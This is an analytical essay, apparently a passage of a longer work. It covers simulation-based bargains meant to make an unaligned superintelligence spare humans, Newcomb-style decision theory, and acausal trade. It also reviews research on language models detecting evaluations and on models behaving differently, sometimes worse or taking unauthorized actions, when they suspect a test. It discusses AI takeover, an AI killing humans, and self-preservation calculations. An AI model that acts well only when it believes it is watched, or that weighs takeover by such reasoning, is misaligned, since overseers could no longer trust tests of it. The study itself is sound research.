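Whether an AI is simulated affects its choice only if the simulators reward or punish what it does. Nelson suggested in a 2007 message-board post that such incentives could protect humans from a hostile AI, and Bostrom later called the idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence*. Nate Soares argued against several versions of it. In his view, humans cannot fool a superintelligence with simulations run on today's computers, get half the universe in exchange for less than half, or bargain with resources that the AI itself would have to give them. He also saw no particular reason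 to expect the simulators to give an AI extra resources for being nice to humans.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* tries to give that reason. In Matolcsi's plan, the rewards come from worlds where humans build a superintelligent AI that shares their aims (that is, they solve alignment) and settle much of the universe. These humans then simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. An AI that takes over in one of these simulations earns a reward if it prevents the creation of other dangerous AIs, leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and changes its own code so that it can never harm them. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before making this commitment, can expect at best to be given a server to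 run on.

Suppose the AI wants to control as many real planets as possible, and that opposed simulators would pay ten planets for killing humans. Its choice then looks like this:

| | The world is real (B) | Friendly simulators (R) | Opposed simulators (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare humans | −1 | +10 | 0 |
| Kill humans | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives −1, +10 and −10, the same payoffs as in the standard example. Sparing humans is better when u exceeds 0.1 if there are no opponents, and when u − v exceeds 0.1 if there are. Matolcsi's other offers give different thresholds. He would give two planets to an AI that permanently left only some people alive in freedom, which raises the break-even u to 0.5 if the AI still gives up one planet to do so. He would give ten more planets in return for improvements to Earth that he and its inhabitants approve of, which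 lowers the break-even u to 0.05 if the AI gives up nothing extra to make them.

An AI that spares humans may give up much more than Earth. The fastest way to colonize space might be to turn the whole planet into a factory, so sparing humans could delay expansion. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. At a hundred billion planets per galaxy, a one-year delay would lose 3 × 10¹¹ planets, so a reward of ten planets would need a u of about 3 × 10¹⁰. Matolcsi therefore proposes a larger reward. Three galaxies are one part in five billion of the reachable universe, and he thinks a year's delay would lose at most one part in a hundred million even if hostile aliens were also expanding toward us. He believes enough people would contribute to bring the reward to one part in ten million.

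He would offer different terms to an AI that cares only about its own survival. If it killed the humans in the simulation, its chance of survival would be at most 25 percent. Sparing them would raise this to 50 percent, and handing power to a successor that shared human aims would guarantee its survival. If leaving humans alive in the real world lowers such an AI's chance of survival by r, sparing them is better when 0.25u exceeds r. For an r of 0.001, the break-even u is 0.004, well below the 0.1 for the paperclip maximizer.

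Matolcsi accepts that none of these terms would do much to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. If an AI racing against rivals used weapons of mass destruction, it might lose a few planets from its reward, but that loss is small compared with the chance of winning the universe.

### The weight of the worlds that pay

How large u is depends on how often humans succeed. Let h be the weight of the worlds where humans succeed, divided by the weight of the worlds where an AI takes over. Let f be the share of successful civilizations that keep the promise and n the number of simulations each of them runs. If all these worlds exist side by side, there are hfn simulated AIs for every real one, so u = hfn. When a civilization divides a total payment T equally, each simulated AI receives T/n. The number of simulations then cancels out of the expected reward, and without opponents, sparing humans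 is better when

$$h\,f\,T>c$$

where c is what sparing them costs a real AI.

This supports Soares's complaint that the number of simulations adds nothing to the argument. Matolcsi agrees that an AI that maximizes expected value would be indifferent between a million simulations that each give it ten planets and one that gives it ten million planets. He prefers the million simulations because a cruder AI might respond to the probability of being simulated instead of the expected reward.

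His preference is risky if only one history is real. The self-sampling assumption gives a history with a million simulated AIs no more weight than a history with one, so u equals hf for any n. Each AI's expected reward is then hfT/n, which for a million simulations is a millionth of what it would be for one. Running a few simulations with large rewards avoids the problem, because the two rules for self-location agree when n is 1.

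The table assumes that T is one part in ten million of the reachable universe and shows the value of hf at which sparing humans breaks even. Ord's figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each galaxy has a hundred billion planets, one planet is about 7 × 10⁻²² of the total.

| Cost of sparing humans | Share of the reachable universe | Break-even hf |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 7 × 10⁻²² | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
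| A year's delay without aliens | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.002 |
| A year's delay with expanding aliens | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 |

If sparing humans means giving up only a planet, almost any chance of human success is enough to make it worthwhile for the AI, but if it delays the AI by a year, humans might need to succeed about as often as optimists hope.

Soares's doubt is about h. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches. A 20 percent chance of solving alignment may reflect our uncertainty about whether alignment is easy, in which case humans solve it in nearly every branch, or hard, in which case they fail in nearly every branch. It doesn't imply that they solve it in 20 percent of branches. Once an AI has taken over, it has strong evidence that alignment was hard and that h is tiny. At his threshold of 75 even-odds quantum events, h would be 2⁻⁷⁵,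 or about 3 × 10⁻²³.

Matolcsi replied that history is too chaotic for that. A war over Taiwan could halt chip production, or designer babies could grow up to solve the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, argued that Soares's birth depended on perhaps one bit of quantum randomness some 35 years ago. If Soares's career made an AI takeover one ten-billionth less probable, that single bit changed the probability of success by 10⁻¹⁰, far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 such bits would very likely have been enough 50 years ago, but his best guess was that saving a doomed Earth starting from the present would take more. He said he had not thought about it in detail and that an argument could change his mind.

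Greenblatt's lower bound helps more with some losses than others. If h is 10⁻¹⁰ and every successful civilization contributes, they could still compensate an AI for leaving humans one planet. But if a year's delay loses the AI 10⁻⁸ of the universe's resources, compensating it would take a hundred universes. Greenblatt remarked that humans would be in a poor position to trade if they survived in only one branch in ten billion.

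The two sides also disagreed about which survivors count. People in branches that split off recently would care most about us, but on Soares's view almost all of them are dead. Branches that split off long ago include more survivors, but those survivors also have many more doomed populations to save. Matolcsi answered that only the ratio of saved to doomed worlds matters, and that he saw no reason to start the count at the present rather than 200 years ago. Greenblatt would also count aliens. He guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources and that some of it would give up resources to prevent exterminations.

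If alignment is hard because of facts about computer science, a capable AI could work this out and conclude that no human civilization is likely to be simulating it. Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could interfere with a simulated AI's thinking so that it always reaches this conclusion, though he is not sure that interfering would be ethical. A real AI that reached the same conclusion would then have less reason to trust it. The simulators could also portray humanity as less competent than it was, which would suggest to the AI that more capable versions had succeeded elsewhere.

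In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai questioned the share f. He argued that one part in a hundred million seems trivial now partly because extra money soon stops being useful to us. Future utilitarians who could turn every planet into something they valued would lose much more by giving up the same fraction. Soares suspected that one large universe is worth more than twice as much as two small ones, so the survivors might not want to make the trade. Matolcsi wants to commit now because he expects to feel less urgency once he and his friends are safe. A few dissenters with their own resources would be enough to support the one-planet version, but if sparing humans causes a delay, a hundredfold fall in f could lead the AI not to spare them.

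Even if h and f are high, humans may not be the only ones offering the AI a trade. Soares pointed out that an AI in another branch might offer it two planets of paperclips if it used Earth to make staples. The AI can use Earth only once, so the human offer has to be worth more to it than Earth itself and every other offer.

### Simulations run by the AI that wins

Lucius Bushnaq objects that a victorious AI could run simulations too. Suppose the AI initially gives humans a probability p of winning, and humans who win would run s simulations. After taking over, the AI can run about sp/p′ simulations of its own early life, which reduces the probability that its younger self is in a human-run simulation to about p′. If p is 0.001 and s is a million, the AI needs only 100,000 simulations to bring this probability down to 1 percent. Because humans rarely win, they have to run many more simulations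 than the AI for the same effect.

Diluting the probability would sway an AI that acts on whichever scenario seems most likely, but not one that maximizes expected value. If the AI's own simulations give no reward for either choice, their column in the decision table contains only zeros. With u = 1, sparing humans still has a total of −1 + 10 = 9, even if there are a thousand counter-simulations for every friendly one. To change the decision, the victorious AI would have to reward simulated AIs for killing humans. Matolcsi replied similarly that the AI would mainly need resources to outbid humanity for the simulated AIs' cooperation.

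Suppose these AIs have different goals, so every planet the AI gives them is a loss. To cancel the human offer, v must be at least u − 0.1, which means giving away 10v planets for each real AI that wins. At u = 0.15, the AI would give up half a planet to gain one, Earth, but at u = 1 it would give up nine. Counter-simulations are therefore worthwhile only when u is between 0.1 and 0.2.

If the simulated AIs share the simulator's goals, the simulator loses nothing by rewarding them, but the rewards don't motivate them either. For example, if a paperclip maximizer gives ten planets to a simulated copy of itself, the planets will be used to make paperclips either way. A simulated AI that cares about the total number of paperclips therefore has no reason to kill humans for such a reward.

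An AI that cares about its own survival might plan to take over, simulate its early life many times and grant every copy a long life. A young AI that expected this would have less to fear from human simulators. Matolcsi says he does not know how to reason about this strategy. He still thinks such an AI would spare humans, because doing so takes few resources and helps if the simulators are human. But he thinks it might no longer hand over power.

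### Whether the AI could tell

The proposal also needs simulations that an AI cannot recognize. They only have to fool an AI just smart enough to take over the world, before it has built anything far more intelligent. If software simulations proved inadequate, Matolcsi suggests using real planets surrounded by fake stars, where life would evolve while tiny hidden robots watched. He finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could become confident that it was not in such a world, since it wouldn't know the physics of the outside world.

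Suppose only a fraction d of the simulations are convincing. An AI that has seen no flaws should then multiply u by d. With u = 10, sparing humans is still better as long as more than 1 percent of the simulations are convincing, but with u = 0.2, at least half must be.

The ban on testing stops the AI from checking whether it is in a simulation before deciding whether to spare humans. If it investigates, it loses the reward in a friendly simulation, but keeps Earth if it is in the real world and finds nothing. Investigating therefore has the same payoffs and break-even ratio as killing humans. *Alignment by default* makes a related argument that the AI would refuse to lower its probability of being simulated, because a simulator would not trust an AI that behaved well only until it found evidence that its world was real.

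Matolcsi expects a real AI to become steadily more confident that it is real as it expands, because simulating such a large universe would take an implausible amount of resources. By then it would have rewritten its code to protect humans. An AI that postponed this step could reconsider with better information, and would probably decide to take Earth.

### When sparing humans costs almost nothing

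*Alignment by default* avoids several of these difficulties by making the AI's sacrifice tiny. It needs no estimate of h, because the AI only has to assign a probability above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to being tested for mercy. One commenter noted that this figure is a share of the Sun's output, which is a tiny part of what an AI that spread through the universe would own. Giving up the sunlight might then be an even smaller loss, but delays and risks would matter much more.

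Because sparing humans would take so little of the AI's resources, the outcome depends on the opposed scenarios, which penalize mercy to different degrees. A simulator who tests for willingness to kill would take everything from an AI that spared humans. One who scores Dyson-sphere designs might deduct only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the uncaptured sunlight. In a contest where only the best AI survives, that same shortfall could make the AI lose everything, but only if a rival came that close. The commenter who raised the opposed scenarios remarked that an AI could pass tests of whether it can trade with its creators or reach its goals unnoticed and still kill everyone, so those tests are practically irrelevant.

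Let u be the prior ratio of a mercy test to the ordinary world, and let v_K, v_D and v_C be the corresponding ratios for tests of killing, design tests and contests. Let δ be the chance that sparing humans loses a contest. If passing or failing is worth as much as everything the AI would otherwise own, sparing humans is better when

$$u>v_K+\delta v_C+4.5\times10^{-10}\,(1+v_D)$$

Design tests hardly matter even if they are a thousand times as common as ordinary worlds, because they and the lost sunlight together add less than a millionth to the right-hand side. If u is 0.01, v_K is 0.001 and v_C is 0.1, sparing humans is better when δ is 0.05, because the right-hand side is about 0.006. When δ is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.011, and killing them is better.

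The post's author argued that in nearly all simulations, human deaths would be an unintended by-product that the AI could avoid with little effort. That is a good answer to design tests and a partial answer to contests, but it doesn't address tests of killing, which the author simply considered very implausible. The author also thought that simulations are less useful the more they differ from reality. The commenter replied that people might make most of their detailed simulations for entertainment, as they do with similar technology now. Such a simulation could reward mercy, cruelty or neither, and the AI would have no way to find out which.

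Another commenter agreed that an AI would spare humans if it believed there was even a 1 in 100,000 chance that killing them would lead to something really bad for it. But he put the probability that it would believe this at only about 3 percent, and most of that 3 percent came from considerations other than simulations.

### Which comparison needs defending

To see how far Matolcsi's conclusion holds, suppose hf can be anything from 10⁻¹³ to 1. This allows for Greenblatt's 10⁻¹⁰ combined with only one civilization in a thousand keeping the promise, but excludes Soares's more pessimistic figures. Suppose also that successful civilizations pay one part in ten million of their resources. Let r be the expected payments for killing humans divided by the expected payments for sparing them. Sparing is then better when

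$$(1-r)\,h\,f\times10^{-7}>c$$

If r is at most one half and sparing humans means giving up one planet, the break-even value of hf is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Every prior in the set gives a higher value, by a factor of at least about seven, so sparing humans is robust. If sparing them causes a year's delay, the break-even value is 0.004 without aliens and 0.2 with them, and in each case some priors in the set fall above it and others below. If 2⁻⁷⁵ were added as a possible value of h, sparing humans would not be robust even if it meant giving up only one planet. If r may reach 1, sparing them is not robust however little the AI gives up and however often humans succeed.

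The conclusion that an AI with these goals should spare humans therefore depends on the sacrifice being small, on h having some lower limit, and on how the simulators who would reward mercy compare with those who would reward killing. On the last point, Matolcsi argues that people who feared for their own lives would have a motive to save others in the same position, and that a successful humanity has at least as much reason to simulate Earth as an unaligned AI does, and probably more. An AI that values planets in proportion to their number would also not give up more than one planet to get Earth.

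This reason covers humans and AIs descended from Earth, but the AI must also consider simulators with no connection to either. Matolcsi concedes that there may be many possible simulators with different goals, and that an AI might then ignore them all or obey whichever seemed most likely. He doubts that many of them are as probable as a successful humanity. But that judgment has to hold for all the other simulators combined, weighted by the reward each would offer, and he does not calculate that total.

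## Predictors, and AI systems that may be under test

A simulator can reward an AI after it acts, but a predictor rewards or punishes it beforehand, based on a forecast of its choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969 (*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, 2026). *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) describes a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

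Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that you perform it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. Let K be the facts that your act cannot influence, such as the contents of the opaque box, and let g be the payoff. The two theories assign an act A these values:

$$V_{\text{evidential}}(A)=\sum_K P(K\mid A)\,g(K,A),\qquad V_{\text{causal}}(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,g(K,A)$$

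Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make. In evidential terms, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p. Taking both is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), since you get the million as well only if the predictor was wrong. One box is better when p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. With a small prize s and a large prize L, the break-even accuracy is

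$$p^*=\frac12+\frac{s}{2L}$$

It rises to 0.55 if the large prize is $10,000, and to 0.9995 if it is $1,001.

In causal terms, your choice cannot change what is in the box. If the million is there with probability q, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q on average and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of q.

Three scenarios make the difference between the theories clearer. In B, the contents of the box are unrelated to your choice. In R, a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time fills the box if it predicts that you will take only that box. In O, an equally accurate predictor fills the box if it predicts that you will take both. The table shows the gain from taking one box instead of two.

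| | No predictor (B) | Ordinary predictor (R) | Opposed predictor (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | −$1,000 | +$979,000 | −$981,000 |
| Causal decision theory | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

For an evidential agent, taking one box is better when 979u − 981v exceeds 1, where u and v are again the prior ratios of R and O to B. If the opposed predictor is left out, a u of about 0.001 is enough. If it is included, the ordinary predictor must also be slightly more probable than the opposed one. A causal agent takes both boxes under every prior, so widening or narrowing Γ makes no difference. An argument that an AI would behave well because something may have predicted its choice therefore depends first on a claim about the AI's decision theory, and only then on a claim about priors.

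One exception is a predictor that works by simulating you. You may be unable to tell whether you are the real person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice does cause the box to be filled or left empty. A causal agent that wants the real person to have the money should take one box if the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

### Disagreement over the theories

In a 2020 survey, about 39 percent of professional philosophers chose both boxes in Newcomb's problem, more than chose any other answer. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly on what it was.

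Someone unsure which theory is right could average over the theories as well as the scenarios. Brian Tomasik has pointed out that this favors taking one box, because with a nearly perfect predictor, doing so gains $999,000 if the evidential view is right and loses only $1,000 if the causal view is right. A 0.1 percent probability for the evidential view would be enough. If the large prize were $1,001, the required probability would be 99.9 percent. The calculation assumes that a one-dollar advantage counts equally under both theories, but neither theory includes that assumption.

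Isaacs and Levinstein reject evidential decision theory because of a different case. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light indicates the result with 90 percent accuracy, red for tails and green for heads. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He knows that he will make the same choice whenever he sees red. If he never pays, a red light means a 90 percent chance of torture, but if he always pays, he may have rigged the light he sees, so the chance is lower. An evidential agent therefore pays, although paying can't change how the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein's calculation relies on a disputed view of how evidence bears on beliefs about one's own location in time.

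Other theories recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem but not paying in John's case. Functional decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Soares, considers what would happen if your decision procedure gave a different output. A predictor that had worked out the procedure's output would then have predicted differently. Updateless decision theory goes further: the agent picks the policy with the highest expected value under its original prior and follows it whatever it later learns, much as the unconditional version of Γ-minimax does for a set of priors.

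*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's published referee report, makes two relevant objections to functional decision theory. First, an agent using the theory needs probabilities for what would follow if a fixed mathematical procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate them. Second, the referee doubts that agents who use the theory do better in general. Someone might set out to punish them and reward causal agents, and an engineer who expected this would be wise not to build an agent that used the theory. So the prior matters to someone deciding which kind of agent to build, even though it makes no difference to what a causal agent does in Newcomb's problem.

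### Counterfactual mugging with an opposed predictor

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid $100 on tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and you have to decide whether to pay.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays. Causal and evidential agents that have learned how the coin landed see a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, so they refuse. Even a causal agent would have committed to paying if it could have done so before the predictor made its forecast, because the commitment would have caused the reward.

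Suppose there might instead be a second predictor, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first. Let m be the prior probability of the first predictor and r that of the second. A policy of paying gains $4,950 under the first and forgoes $10,000 under the second, so it is better when

$$4{,}950\,m>10{,}000\,r\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{m}{r}>2.02$$

The threshold depends on how much the second predictor pays on average. It falls to about 1.01 if the second predictor also tosses a coin and pays only on heads, and rises to 202 if it always pays a million dollars. A fraud who always asks for $100 and never rewards anyone affects the threshold much less, because paying a fraud costs only $100. If frauds are ten times as probable as the first predictor, the threshold rises from 2.02 to about 2.53.

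An analyst who can say only that m/r lies between 0.1 and 10 cannot tell an updateless agent what to do. Suppose there are no frauds and exactly one of the two predictors exists. Being asked for $100 then shows that the first predictor exists, but whether this settles what the agent should do depends on when it fixes its policy.

| When the agent fixes its policy | What it does when asked |
|---|---|
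| Before learning anything | Pays if m/r is above 2.02 |
| After meeting the first predictor but before the toss | Pays, whatever m/r was |
| After the coin lands tails | Refuses, whatever m/r was |

The middle row changes if both predictors can exist at once. An agent that has met the first should then pay only if the chance that the second also exists is below 0.495.

An updateless agent that refuses because m/r is too low would still refuse after seeing proof that the second predictor does not exist. It would learn from the proof which world it is in, but its policy was meant for all the worlds it might have been in. Evidence therefore cannot change the ratio it acts on, even though the two hypotheses predict different observations. How early the agent fixes its policy also matters. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a related theory, cohesive decision theory, under which you should follow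 the plan you would have chosen to commit to at the start of your life. For an AI, it is not obvious whether that means the start of training, the end of training or the start of a conversation, and its prior could be different at each.

### How language models answer such problems

If the choice of decision theory can matter more than the prior, it helps to know which theory AI systems use. The most thorough test is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands a situation, such as facing a predictor or a near copy of itself. The other 130 ask what the model would recommend. According to the research organization Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40 percent of the 407 right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues,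 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a question of this kind, about whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before she plays Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An evidential agent who sees the contents takes both boxes, so a good predictor leaves out the million. If she wears the mask and can't see the contents, she takes one box and probably wins the million.

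A model can understand a decision theory without following it. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which seven leading models from American and Chinese companies all took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the author reduced the large prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that was right 99 percent of the time and calculated expected winnings of about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two. Grok got the same figures but still took one box.

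The author also asked about a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. A simple evidential agent would avoid smoking, because smoking is a sign of having the gene. Every model that answered chose to smoke, which fits functional decision theory better. The author mostly asked each question once and warned that the wording might have affected the answers.

More capable models tend to agree more often with evidential decision theory on DTBench. The correlation is about 0.8 across all the models tested and 0.97 among Anthropic's. However, DTBench seldom distinguishes evidential from functional or updateless reasoning, and when asked directly, models usually say they prefer one of the latter two. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials.

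Training can change such preferences. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games in which it could cooperate with or exploit a copy of itself, and scored each answer against the model's other answers, a method that favored exploitation. Afterward, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory, and about 32 percent of its purely evidential answers on DTBench became purely causal. The games were much simpler than ordinary training, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial models. Wording can also matter. In another informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes by default but took only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

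Developers have begun to track this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit in which other models ran about 4,100 investigations. One score from the audit measures how far the model reasons only about the direct effects of its actions when other considerations could apply, and the result was similar to those of earlier models. None of this evidence shows what a model would do when the stakes are high. An analyst predicting a future AI's choice should therefore treat its decision theory as another unknown and check whether the conclusion holds under each candidate theory.

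### How often a model is facing a test

A developer that tests a model is also a kind of predictor, because it uses the model's behavior in tests to forecast how the model will behave in real use. For a model estimating whether a conversation is a test, the prior ratio is the number of tests divided by the number of real uses, and the Bayes factor depends on how much the conversation resembles a test. Researchers have measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

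In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that classified it as a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts. They summarized each model's scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Companies have since released newer models, so 0.89 is probably not the current maximum.

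A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found an AUROC of up to 0.83 across 1,000 transcripts, and up to 0.95 when models were acting as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. The two studies used different transcripts, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much models improved.

An AUROC doesn't depend on how many tests there are for each real conversation, so it can't be used to estimate the prior ratio. It does give a rough idea of the Bayes factor. This table shows the Bayes factors for a typical test, assuming that the scores for tests and real conversations follow normal curves of equal width.

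| AUROC | Bayes factor for a typical test | Probability of a test if the prior ratio is 0.001 | Probability of a test if the prior ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1.6 | 0.2% | 62% |
| 0.89 | 4.5 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 1.5% | 94% |

If tests are rare, even the best of these models should usually conclude that it is in real use. In the transcripts that Li and colleagues used, the ratio was about 1.24, but that reflects how they assembled the collection.

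The measurements have weaknesses. Asking a model whether it is being tested may suggest to it that it is, and nobody has checked whether models answer honestly. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues found that 11 percent of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. Using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower the measured AUROC by up to 0.08.

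Other researchers study the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a model can represent this difference without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) draws on eight experiments with 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

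### How behavior changes when a model suspects a test

Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about this possibility in up to a third of runs in some tests for deceptive behavior. They also write that Anthropic reported a rise in such remarks from 20 to 80 percent of cases during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The absence of such remarks doesn't show that a model is unaware of a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 reasoned about tests and grading at significant rates without always putting this into words.

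This awareness can improve behavior in tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it believes it is being tested, but breaks one in 5 percent of the conversations it believes are real. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, testers will see a violation rate of 1 percent. If it mistakes 20 percent of real conversations for tests, the rate in real use will be 4 percent.

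Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to examine transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some of them, the model privately treated the situation as a test and behaved well. In others, it treated the environment as fake and complied with a request it was supposed to refuse, or took an unauthorized action. Anthropic did not consider these findings signs of serious misalignment, but they show that a higher probability of being tested does not always lead to better behavior. Anyone who argues that an AI will behave well because it may be under test therefore has to establish the direction of the effect as well as the ratio.

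### What counting can and cannot settle

A developer can count the tests it runs on a current model and the model's real conversations, which gives the average ratio of tests to conversations. It also knows what each test rewards. Anthropic's audit, for example, marks models down both for refusing harmless requests and for reckless actions, so some tests favor caution and others penalize it. The developer can count the tests of each kind, but the model has to guess how many there are.

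The average may differ greatly from the ratio in the situations that matter most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares the UK AI Security Institute's tests with its staff's real use of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details.

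Suppose there have been 1,000 tests of some dangerous opportunity and no real cases. With the near-ignorant set of priors from the disease example, the probability that the next case is real lies between 0 and 0.2 percent. This assumes the next case is like the previous ones, which may not be true for a more capable future system. The first AI with a real chance to seize power would be in a situation that no earlier AI had faced outside a test, and the ratio of tests to real cases for that situation would depend on how many convincing tests its developers had run.

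The required ratio of tests to real opportunities also depends on the stakes. If the AI would gain 1,000 times as much from a real opportunity as it would lose by failing a test, tests would have to be more than 1,000 times as common as real opportunities for behaving well to have the higher expected value. Developers can run more tests, but they cannot count future opportunities, and their records would not show whether the whole world was a test run by a simulator.

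## Acausal trade, cooperation and threats

In acausal trade, two agents that can never affect each other both act as predictors, meaning that each studies the agent it will reward or punish. For example, one AI might want paperclips while another, in a galaxy too far away for any signal to reach, wants staples. Each could make some of what the other wants using few of its resources. Neither can check whether the other delivers, so each builds a model of the other and cooperates only if it predicts from the model that the other would do the same. Matolcsi's offer of planets in exchange for sparing humans is a trade of this kind.

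Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, relies on similarity between agents instead. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and reply without consulting the others. A reply of C gives every other player $2, and a reply of D gives the sender $5. D pays more whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D. Because the players think alike, a player who chooses C has evidence that the others will too. Oesterheld argues that a large universe puts us in a similar game, because it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things.

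Acausal trade and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) require different knowledge. In acausal trade, each agent must know the other well enough to predict whether it will reciprocate. Each agent's model of the other must then include the other's model of it, so the reasoning can go in circles, although Oesterheld notes that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes avoid this. An agent engaged in ECL needs only a belief about how its choice correlates with other agents' choices and a rough idea of what those agents value. It may even help agents that could never help it. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no principled distinction between the two, because predicting a similar but not identical agent raises many of the same problems. He thinks humans might be able to engage in ECL, but that acausal trade is probably feasible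 only for superhuman AIs.

### When cooperating pays

Let c be what an agent gives up by cooperating, and N the number of other agents whose choices correlate with its own. Let ρ be how much higher each one's probability of cooperating is if the agent itself cooperates, and b the average benefit to the agent's values from each one that does. The expected gain from cooperating is

$$G=N\rho b-c$$

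Cooperating breaks even when Nρb equals c. In Hofstadter's game, N is 19, b is $2 and c is $5, so cooperating is better when ρ exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13.

With more agents, a much weaker correlation can be enough. Suppose there are a million distant agents, ρ is 0.001, b is 0.01 and c is 5. Cooperating is then evidence of 1,000 additional cooperators, whose help is worth 10, so the net gain is 5. Oesterheld says this is usually not Pascal's mugging, because many nearly independent small chances add up to an effect that is almost certain to occur. This reasoning assumes the correlations exist. If there is a 1 percent chance that ρ is 0.1 for everyone and a 99 percent chance that it is 0 for everyone, the average ρ is still 0.001, but the whole expected gain comes from one improbable hypothesis.

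The benefit b is just as uncertain. Oesterheld lists several conditions for cooperation to work. Partners must care about consequences, including those in distant parts of the universe. Others must be able to work out what the partners value and promote it, and the exchange must leave everyone better off.

A larger universe doesn't always raise the product. In one of Oesterheld's calculations, n agents all have different values, and each cooperator helps k of them at random. The chance that a given cooperator helps any particular agent is k/n, so adding agents gives each one more potential helpers but a proportionally smaller chance of help from each, and n cancels out. If the correlation ρ is 1, cooperating is better whenever the total benefit a cooperator provides to others exceeds what it gives up. If ρ is 0.01, the benefit has to exceed 100 times what it gives up.

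The number of agents matters when each contribution benefits everyone at once. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy to simulate themselves or to create something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Suppose each person values a galaxy of the shared good only 0.0001 times as much as a galaxy of self-simulations. Acting alone, nobody would choose the shared good. But if ρ is 0.02, choosing it is evidence of 20,000 more such galaxies, which that person values as much as 2 galaxies of self-simulations, while giving up only 1.

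### Agents that reduce the gain

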